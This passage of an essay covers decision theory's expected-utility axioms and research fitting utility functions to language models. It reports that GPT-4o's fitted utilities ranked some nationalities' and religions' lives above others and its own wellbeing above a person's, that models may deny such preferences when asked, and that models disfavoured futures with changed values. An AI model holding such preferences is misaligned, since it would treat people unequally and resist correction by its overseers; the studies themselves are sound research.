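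For *continuity*, the analyst offers the middle outcome against gambles with smaller and smaller risks of the worst outcome. One of Gustafsson's examples is a person who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. If the person refuses a risk of one in a thousand, the loss from one bar to death must be at least about a thousand times the gain from one bar to two, and if they refuse one in a million, at least about a million times. As with the robot that refused all risk of destruction, no finite list of refusals proves a violation, but an estimate that grows with every smaller risk on offer is a warning sign, because it depends on which risks the questionnaire includes rather than on the person's preferences. The analyst can then switch to a *lexicographic* model, which compares lotteries by their chance of death and considers candy only when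 those chances are equal.

To test *independence*, the analyst asks the agent to choose between two lotteries, mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and asks again. The axiom fails if the agent's preference reverses.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known test of independence in 1953. In a modern version, L1 pays $1 million for certain. L2 has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 has an 11% chance of $1 million, L4 has a 10% chance of $5 million, and both otherwise pay nothing. The table shows the four lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

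| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose L1 over L2, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million, but choose L4 over L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and $5 million is the larger prize. Suppose a utility function u fits both choices. Since L1 ≻ L2,

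u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

Since L4 ≻ L3,

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0).

Subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

which contradicts the earlier result. No utilities for the three sums fit both choices, however cautious the person is. The table shows why. On tickets 1 to 11, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. Only tickets 12 to 100 differ between the two questions, and within each question those tickets pay the same whichever lottery the person picks. (An analyst could remove the contradiction by treating "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as a separate outcome, with the drawbacks described earlier.)

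A related test, for the *common ratio effect*, multiplies the chance of winning in both lotteries by the same number. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Multiplying both chances in the first pair by 2/3 gives the second pair.

These patterns are well known, but many people don't show them. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of experiments with real money, in which 16% of people's answers showed the Allais pattern. In the median experiment, the figure was 13.7%.

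### Telling a violation from noise

When answers are noisy, some reversals happen by chance. The obvious check is to compare how often the two possible reversals occur, assuming chance produces both equally often. The same 2024 paper cites a study in which 15.6% of answers showed the common ratio effect and 12.9% showed the opposite pattern. If people made a mistake on 15% of questions and had no other reason to reverse, each pattern would appear about 13% of the time, so most of these reversals could be noise.

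But this check can also find a violation where there is none. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with the logit noise described earlier and β = 10, and that a sure sum beats a gamble by 0.2 in expected utility. The agent takes the sure sum 88% of the time. If we cut the chance of winning in each option to a quarter of its original value, the difference in expected utility falls to 0.05, and the agent takes the safer option only 62% of the time. It will switch from the safer option to the riskier one in 33% of pairs of answers, and the other way in only 7%. This looks like a strong common ratio effect, but the agent's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

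In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recommend a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the majority choice changes. They prove that several standard kinds of noise can't make an expected utility maximiser fail this test. The agent above passes because it prefers the safer option more than half of the time in both questions. An earlier survey of 143 experiments found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of them. Under the stricter test, 41% of the experiments show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

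McGranaghan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2024. They asked people to name sums that matched each lottery, instead of asking them to choose, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that averages of such sums can mislead. If an agent is risk-averse, noise that is symmetric in utility becomes lopsided in dollars, so an expected utility maximiser can give different averages for the two questions. However, their own test of the choices in the 2024 data found the effect and its reverse equally often, at 10% each. They attribute this to the prizes and probabilities. Earlier experimenters had mostly used a narrow range of values, and the effect weakens outside it.

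The stricter test is safest with one agent that answers many times, because a crowd can change its majority choice without any member violating independence. Suppose 60% of people prefer the sure sum by 0.2 and 40% prefer the gamble by 0.6, with the same noise as before. Then 53% choose the sure sum, but only 45% choose the safer option after we cut the chances to a quarter. The number of repetitions also matters. If one agent answers each question 100 times, a share near one half has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a fall from 65% to 35% is clear evidence and a fall from 52% to 48% is not.

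### Sets of utility functions

Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). In 1962, he showed that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function that agrees with all the preferences the agent does have. But that function also predicts preferences between options that the agent doesn't rank.

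Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable continuity condition, there is a set U such that

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

The agent prefers one lottery to another only if every utility function in U ranks it higher. If the functions rank the two lotteries differently, the agent has no ranking of them. When U contains a single function, this reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

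Suppose two functions describe the delivery robot.

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Returned to depot | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 |

The robot can either arrive late for certain or take a gamble that ends in arriving on time or in destruction. It prefers arriving late if the gamble's chance of arriving on time is below 0.7, and prefers the gamble if the chance is above 0.9. In between, it has no ranking. Raising the chance from 0.75 to 0.8 improves the gamble but still leaves the robot without a ranking, which is the pattern that the completeness test is designed to detect. If the robot picks at random in this range, an analyst who assumes completeness might report a utility of 0.8 for arriving late and treat the inconsistent choices as noise.

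To fit a set, the analyst looks for both ends of the range instead of a single indifference point. The analyst also has to ask about the middle outcomes directly, because the ranges for separate outcomes are not enough. In the table, "late" ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 and "returned" from 0.5 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, but both functions put "late" above "returned", so the robot always prefers "late". The set is not unique, since adding an average of u₁ and u₂ would leave every preference the same.

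A set of utility functions makes fewer predictions than a single function. It rules out an option when an alternative has higher expected utility under every function in the set, but it doesn't predict which of two unranked options the agent will take. An analyst who needs that prediction has to model the agent's tie-breaking habits separately.

### Weighted probabilities

If independence fails, the usual replacement keeps a single utility function but lets the agent weight probabilities. John Quiggin proposed the *rank-dependent* model in 1982. List the outcomes of a lottery from best to worst, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let w be an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The value of the lottery is

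V(L) = π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ),

where π₁ = w(p₁) and each later weight is

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The weight on an outcome is therefore the increase in w when we add that outcome's probability to the chance of getting something better. If w(p) = p, the weights equal the probabilities and V is expected utility.

The ranking prevents an agent from preferring a sure amount to a lottery that always pays more. Suppose an agent values money linearly and squares each probability separately. It values an even chance of $100 or $99 at 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 99 = 49.75, so it would rather have $60 for certain. In the rank-dependent model with w(p) = p², the weights are 0.25 for $100 and 0.75 for $99, so the lottery is worth 99.25.

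The same weighting function can produce the Allais choices. Measure money in millions and let u(x) = √x, so that u(5) ≈ 2.236. Then

V(L1) = 1

V(L2) = 0.1² × 2.236 + (0.99² − 0.1²) × 1 ≈ 0.992

V(L3) = 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012

V(L4) = 0.1² × 2.236 ≈ 0.022.

The agent chooses L1 and L4, as many people do. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by raising it from 10% to 11%.

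Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory*, from 1979, also weights probabilities, but it measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, which is often what the person already has. Losses count for more than equal gains. In the original version, each probability had its own weight, so the theory could predict that someone would prefer a lottery that always pays less. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this in 1992 by making the weights depend on how the outcomes rank. In their estimates, people give too much weight to small chances of a gain and too little to large ones. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99% chance about 0.91. To fit this model, the analyst has to know the reference point and estimate a utility curve, a weighting function and the extra weight on losses.

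With so much freedom, different models can fit the same answer. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $50 for certain and a 0.71 chance of $100 (otherwise nothing). If it maximises expected utility, and we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, then u($50) = 0.71. The agent might instead value money linearly, so that u($50) = 0.5, and weight a probability p as p². Since 0.71² ≈ 0.5, this fits equally well. The agent values the first $50 much more than the second under the expected utility model, whereas under the other model it values them equally but is pessimistic about gambles.

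The table shows the chance of $100, otherwise nothing, that each model treats as equal to three different options.

| Option | Expected utility, u($50) = 0.71 | Linear utility, weight p² |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for certain | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Even chance of $50 or nothing | 0.355 | 0.354 |
| Even chance of $100 or $50 | 0.855 | 0.79 |

More questions like the first two would not tell the two agents apart. If the expected utility agent's curve is u(x) = √x, it values a chance p of winning x at p√x, while the other agent values it at p²x. Since p²x is the square of p√x, both agents rank all single-prize gambles the same way.

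The last option separates them because both of its outcomes are above zero. If we offered it against an 82% chance of $100, the expected utility agent would choose the even chance of $100 or $50, and the other agent would choose the 82% chance. This also tests independence. The agent was indifferent between $50 and a 0.71 chance of $100. If we mix each of these with the same 50% chance of $100, an expected utility maximiser should be indifferent between the even chance of $100 or $50 and a 0.855 chance of $100. The trade-off method would also tell the agents apart, because its answers don't depend on how an agent weights probabilities.

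Since a weighting function w makes a model more flexible, the analyst should keep it only if it improves predictions of held-out choices. If it does, the agent has no VNM utility over the listed outcomes. The fitted u is part of a different model, and using it to predict choices also requires w.

### Money pumps

We could skip this testing if we could assume that a capable agent satisfies the axioms. The main argument for that assumption is that violating any axiom, not only having cyclic preferences, exposes an agent to money pumps, in which it pays for something it could have kept for free.

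*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 and three possible jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with a contract for A, the academic pays the dean $20 for each exchange, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

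Someone who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this loss. They can see that if they moved from C to B, they would also accept the last offer and end up back at A, having paid $60 in total. They therefore stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim in the standard argument treats every choice as the last.

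Gustafsson accepts the objection and changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the meeting and let the academic keep A for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if they refuse that, he offers C for free. Accepting any offer ends the meeting. The academic reasons backwards. They would accept C at the end, because they prefer it to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So the opening offer is a choice between B for free and A for $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay despite planning ahead, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

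Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money-pump argument covers only cycles of strict preference. It doesn't cover an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Gustafsson deals with such cases by making some options slightly worse, which turns the indifferences into strict preferences and creates a cycle. His full argument for transitivity also assumes completeness, to rule out an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C.

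A similar money pump exploits violations of independence. Suppose the person who prefers $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, holds a two-stage ticket. It has a 2/3 chance of surviving to the second stage, where it gives a 1/2 chance of $3 million. An exploiter announces that he will offer $1 million for the ticket if it survives. The owner knows they would accept, which would leave them now with a 2/3 chance of $1 million instead of the 1/3 chance of $3 million they prefer. So they pay the exploiter $100 now not to make the offer. They could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both the $100 deal and the later offer. An agent that satisfies independence can't be exploited this way, and *Money pumping* sketches why. If the agent trades one lottery for a better one, it must be better off after at least one result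 of the draw, so no series of trades it would accept can bring it back to where it started in every case.

Violating continuity exposes an agent only to a near-pump. An agent that won't accept any risk of the worst outcome will pay a penny to remove that risk, whether it is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets the risk removed in return.

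Completeness is the hardest case. Suppose an agent has no ranking between A and B, and none between B and A−, which is A minus a dollar. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, and so lose a dollar. But nothing forces it to make either trade. Gustafsson therefore adds stages and assumes that the agent is cautious, which means that it avoids a step that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. The agent holds A and can:

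1. pay $1 to leave with A, or continue;
2. leave with A minus $2, or continue;
3. leave with B, or continue;
4. choose between A and B minus $1.

At stage 4 the agent might choose B minus $1, so at stage 3 it cautiously takes B. At stage 2 it then chooses between A minus $2 and B, which it can't rank, so it might take A minus $2. At stage 1 it therefore pays the dollar to avoid that risk, although A was available for nothing at stage 4.

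### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some AI safety writers make a stronger claim than Gustafsson's. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the pump for cyclic preferences one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". On this view, these theorems show that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility must follow a *dominated strategy*, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.

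The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem give conditions under which a utility function exists, and neither involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments don't prove the claim either, because they rely on disputable assumptions about how agents choose.

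Thornley challenges one of those assumptions, that an agent ignores the options it has already turned down. He suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one turned down earlier. Under this policy, an agent that traded A for B would refuse A−. In Gustafsson's four-stage example, an agent that had turned down B would take A at the end, so it wouldn't need to pay at the start. The policy also never makes an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences act against a preference. It could do so only if every option still available were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent with foresight would have avoided reaching that point.

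One reply is that a theorem of this kind does exist. If an agent has a price for every swap between two states of the world, and no series of swaps can leave it where it began with less money, then it can't have cyclic preferences. Thornley accepts this but answers that expected utility requires much more than the absence of cycles. The commenter who proposed the theorem acknowledges that it also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. Another reply is that Thornley has found a missing condition, not a serious mistake, because people often leave out assumptions when they summarise a theorem in ordinary language. But completeness is a large omission, since it is one of the axioms that the argument was supposed to establish.

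Gustafsson objects to the policy in his book. He argues that once the agent has given up A, the fact that it could have kept A is a sunk cost, so if it has no preference between B and A−, nothing makes it irrational to take A−. He may be right about rationality, but Thornley is asking what capable AI systems will do. For that question, it is enough that a system could follow the policy and would have a good reason to. An agent with cyclic strict preferences can't avoid the loss this way, because it would have to refuse a trade it prefers.

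Gustafsson has shown that violations of completeness, transitivity and independence lead to sure losses for agents that choose in the way he describes. Thornley has shown that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid those losses by choosing differently. This also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for the usual forms of independence, because they assume completeness. An observer could also misread an agent that follows Thornley's policy, because it refuses A− after giving up A but might accept A− if it had never had A. If the record of choices leaves out this history, the refusals look like noise.

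### Whether a capable system would remove its violations

Bales suspects that the completeness argument succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, but he rejects the wider argument on other grounds. It depends on there being a money pump against violations of every axiom, and there is none for continuity. It also depends on capable systems avoiding being exploitable, and Bales doubts that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks.

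Satisfying the axioms brings little benefit if nobody can run a money pump against the agent. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. An exploiter can also lie to the agent, threaten it or use superior knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against any of these. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member's preferences are transitive.

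Making an agent fully consistent takes computation, as well as effort that developers could have spent on other abilities. It may also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose a system with cyclic preferences, which prefers C to A, builds a successor with transitive ones. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to get A, which the original system would consider worse than a waste of money.

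According to AI Impacts, the threat of losses changes an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, and the agent both wants to fix the problem and can change its own preferences.

Some powerful optimisers may never satisfy the axioms. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests an economy as an example. People who care a great deal about a possible flood spend money preparing for it, which leaves them less influence over what happens if there is no flood. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes what the economy as a whole "prefers" in dry weather, which violates independence. The example is tentative because an economy doesn't have preferences in the way a person does, but economies do become more productive without becoming more consistent in this sense.

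Bales defends the weaker conclusion that the risk of exploitation will push capable systems closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations that they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. For a trained system, these may be situations similar to its training. If he is right, the remaining violations will be in unfamiliar choices, and an analyst who tests the axioms only on familiar choices will miss them.

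## Measuring the utilities of language models

A language model can read descriptions of two outcomes and choose between them with a single letter, so an analyst can give it far more choices than a person would answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities over 500 outcomes for 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models grow. Other groups have since tested newer models, some checking whether the answers are consistent and others whether the fitted utilities predict anything a model does outside the questionnaire.

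### Five hundred outcomes

The outcomes are short texts. Some are about the model itself ("You receive a kayak"), some are about the wider world (an asteroid devastates the Earth, or the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2%), and some are about other AI systems (a selection of AIs become citizens of Japan). Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes to the model, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times, at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model answers. At 1 the model samples answers according to the probabilities it has computed, whereas at 0 it always gives the most probable answer.

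Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked the language model to compare only some of them. They started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a Thurstone model, which treats each outcome's utility as normally distributed. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in the fewest comparisons, and refitted the Thurstone model.

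The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for more capable models, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer as capability increased. The probability of a cycle in a randomly chosen triple of outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for an agent that answers at random. More capable models also picked the same outcome more consistently when the researchers repeated a question or swapped the options. Mazeika and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of completeness. That inference is doubtful, because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes also satisfies completeness, and an agent forced to choose must pick an outcome even if its preferences don't rank the two.

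The researchers repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels and wordings, and after long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these variations. However, extreme cases raise the correlation, since an asteroid strike will rank far below a free kayak in any language. The correlation is weaker evidence about close comparisons, where wording is most likely to matter.

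The utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable, perhaps because developers train them on similar text. GPT-4o discounted delayed payments steeply at first and then more slowly, as people tend to. More capable models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

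### Lotteries in the questionnaire

As with the delivery robot, distances between utilities fitted to how often answers flip need not match the odds an agent would accept. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by adding lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They treated each lottery as one more outcome, fitted a utility to it from the model's choices, and compared that with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The two are equal for a VNM utility. The average difference between them was smaller for more capable models.

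They found the same trend for uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the fitted utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly equal to the average over individual candidates. Across models, the error in these cases had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU score. These cases are harder to interpret, because the average depends on the probability the model assigns to each candidate winning as well as the utility it assigns to that outcome.

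The lottery results are evidence for a VNM utility, since nothing in the fitting procedure forces a lottery's utility to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. But a small error is weaker evidence when the outcomes have similar utilities. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. If two sums of money are 0.4 apart on this scale, a model that places an even chance of either anywhere between them is off by at most 0.2, even if it ignores the probabilities. A more demanding test would use two outcomes with very different utilities, vary the probabilities, and check that the lottery's utility rises linearly with the probability of the better outcome. The design also has no pairs like the Allais choices, so a violation of independence would show up only as a larger average error.

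### What the answers measure

In a well-run experiment, the experimenter plays the lottery a person picks and pays out the prize. No lottery is played when a language model answers "A", so Mazeika and colleagues describe their data as mainly stated preferences. Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when large prizes were real rather than hypothetical, and nobody knows how real outcomes would affect a language model's choices.

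The answers also depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". For example, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000 in both orders, but when the choice was between $3,000 and the car, it answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models repeat a letter to express indifference when the format leaves no other way. They averaged the two orders, which turns these cases into even splits. The fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better.

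Incomplete preferences would produce the same pattern. As with the teaching job, small increases in the sum would help to tell the two apart.

Averaging over the two orders can also distort the distances between utilities. Suppose a model would choose x over y 73% of the time if order had no effect, which is a log-odds of 1, and suppose a bias towards "A" adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. The model then chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 55%. If the underlying preference were 98%, the average would be 87%. In a Thurstone fit with equal noise, averaging shrinks the utility gap to about a fifth of its proper size in the first case and about half in the second.

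The design is therefore only a partial VNM measurement. It gives a ranking that is well supported for capable models, and utility differences that roughly pass one test on lotteries. It does not give the odds at which a model is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble, because nobody varied the odds until the model switched its choice.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely quotable results depend heavily on those distances. Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes such as saving N people of a given nationality, for several values of N, and fitted a curve for each group:

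U(N) = a ln N + b.

If a number of people from one group has the same fitted utility as a number from another, the ratio of those numbers gives an exchange rate between the groups. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. When someone asks the model directly about such preferences, its answer may be a denial.

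The AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi has cautioned against reading these exchange rates literally, and the calculation itself gives reasons for care. The questions asked which of two rescues was preferable. They did not ask the model to sacrifice ten people to save one. The number ten comes from the curves. If groups X and Y have the same slope a, then N people from X are worth the same as M from Y when

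N/M = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a).

Because of the exponential, a modest difference in utility becomes a large exchange rate when the slope is shallow. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted similar utilities to seven newer models, and their figures for one of them, GLM-5.1, show the sizes involved. Saving 1,000 Buddhists has a utility of 2.06 and saving one has a utility of −2.18, so a logarithmic curve through these points has a slope of about 0.61. An error of 0.43 in the utility of one group would double its exchange rate, and a difference of 1.4 would produce a rate of ten to one. Saving 1,000 Jewish people has a utility of 2.07, which is a rate of only about 1.02 to one against Buddhists. (These are two of the three highest-ranked outcomes, so other groups may differ more.)

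Even these gaps have a weak basis. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to 0 for this step, so a model's answers barely vary. Each comparison therefore has only three possible results: a win for one outcome, a win for the other, or a draw when the answer changes with the order of the options. These results support a ranking but give little information about the size of the gaps.

A logarithmic curve also has strange consequences if we treat it as a VNM utility. A model with this utility would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or 100, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. The gamble saves 50.5 people on average, so a model that compared options by the expected number of lives saved would choose the gamble. Asking the model about such gambles would show whether the curve describes how it trades off lives or only how its answers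 to other questions vary.

The short descriptions also leave a lot to guess. "People from Norway" and "people from Sudan" may suggest different ages, or different chances that somebody else will help. In Zhou and Ackerman's rankings, the top outcomes often involve saving people from poor countries such as Sudan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while Norway, Finland and Germany appear near the bottom. A guess about need might explain some of this, but not why GPT-4o put Japan so far above the United States. The evidence does support the narrower claim that GPT-4o's answers systematically favour some nationalities and religions over others when the question forces a choice, and this bias is worth correcting whatever the right exchange rate is.

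### Testing the axioms on newer models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote separate questions to test each of the four axioms, which Mazeika and colleagues had not tested individually. For completeness, they reversed the order of the options and counted a violation if the model changed its answer or called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in triples of options, some about money and some about moral choices. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points and checked that the model switched only once. For independence, they checked whether mixing in a third lottery reversed the model's choice. Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied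 the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

The questions about continuity and independence were easier to satisfy than the axioms they were meant to test, because the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. In one example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants more money takes the first, including people whose Allais choices violate independence. Checking for a single switch tests monotonicity rather than continuity, and because the worst outcome is $10, the questions include no catastrophe that an agent might refuse to risk at any odds. Passing these tests shows that a model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic.

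Tak and colleagues also posed gambles without giving a goal. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, switched to the gamble almost exactly where its average payout exceeded the sure sum. This fits a VNM utility that is linear in money, but a model treating the question as an arithmetic exercise would make the same choices. One printed reasoning trace, for a choice between $20 and $30, includes a statement that an AI cannot receive money, a guess at what the user is testing and the conclusion that the reply should be "Indifferent", but the model then chose the $30.

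The prompt can greatly change a model's utilities. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When they told it to act angry, it took gambles that paid less on average than the sure sum. Mazeika and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to simulate politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and the analyst has to show separately that it holds under other prompts.

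In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of financial portfolios. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of both portfolios and asked for a one-letter answer. For the seven open-weight models, they could calculate the exact choice probabilities from a single run, without sampling answers. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word or letter. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, as in the logit form of the random utility model.

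Buchanan and Foster point out that the scores within one question always form a consistent ranking, so a test of consistency has to compare answers across questions. All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Transitivity scores were also high, with eleven models scoring between 0.957 and 1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.857.

The models did badly when only the presentation changed. Given two identical portfolios, most models nearly always chose the same label, as GPT-4o did with the car and the $3,000. Before running their other tests, Buchanan and Foster corrected for this bias by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages. This removes the bias exactly if it adds a constant to the log-odds.

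The models also violated the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added. This condition is different from the independence axiom. On a scale where 1 means no change, average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). If we treat each average as a single comparison, the odds changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and 1.2 for Llama.

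That comparison makes Llama look more stable than it is, because its choices respond only weakly to the portfolios. An extra percentage point of return raises the log-odds by about 1.48 for Gemma 4 but only 0.04 for Llama. The third portfolio shifted Gemma 4's valuation by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's by about 4.1. By this rough conversion, Gemma 4 has the most stable utilities of the seven open-weight models, despite having the worst score.

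To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function u(x) = x − βx², where x is the return in percent. Its expected value depends only on the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

EU = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

Every model was risk-averse (β > 0), with estimates of β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 8% and 20%. Qwen should prefer the first and Ministral the second. Someone who delegates the decision without specifying how much risk to take could therefore get a different portfolio depending on the model.

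The function is a useful summary of these choices but a poor guide to the utility of particular returns. With Ministral's β, utility peaks at a return of about 44%, so the function gives a 60% return a lower utility than a 40% one. This prediction is implausible, but the data do not test it, because no question offered the model sure returns or lotteries with listed outcomes. The data also do not test the VNM continuity axiom, because the paths between portfolios changed returns and risks rather than mixing probabilities.

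### Judging what a person would pay

Developers also use language models to estimate other people's preferences. A program might give a model a traveller's description of what they like, ask it for some valuations, fit a utility function to them and book a flight. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tests whether one utility function can reproduce such valuations. The results concern the model's judgement of a described person, so they do not bear directly on the model's own preferences. But the models tested include some of the most capable in any of these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

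Researchers asked language models two kinds of question about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The first kind asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The second gave prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind of question are $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. Buying the $300 ticket would leave the person $100 better off, and buying the $350 ticket would leave them $150 better off. The model should therefore answer the second kind of question with a price increase of $50.

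Ford and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 300 questions from each of six models. They divided the questions into nine groups, each about one set of items and one described person, and found the best-fitting utilities for each group. For five models, the remaining errors were too large to be due to chance in all nine groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, they were too large in four. The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In direct comparisons between the two kinds of question, the answers disagreed about which offer the person should prefer in 2% to 12.5% of cases.

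Qwen failed fewer tests, probably because its answers varied so much between repetitions that the test could not detect the inconsistency. Its answers were not more consistent, and its error for hotels was the largest of all, at 45%. This is a reason to look at the size of an error as well as its significance. Ford and colleagues had no human data, so we don't know whether people would do better. Standard gambles and the trade-off method give different utilities for the same person, and the inconsistency here may be of the same kind.

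### Attaching preferred outcomes to a task

A fitted utility function would be more worrying, or more useful, if the model acted on it. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with free-text questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions are still similar to the ones used to fit the utilities, since the model only has to state which outcome it prefers.

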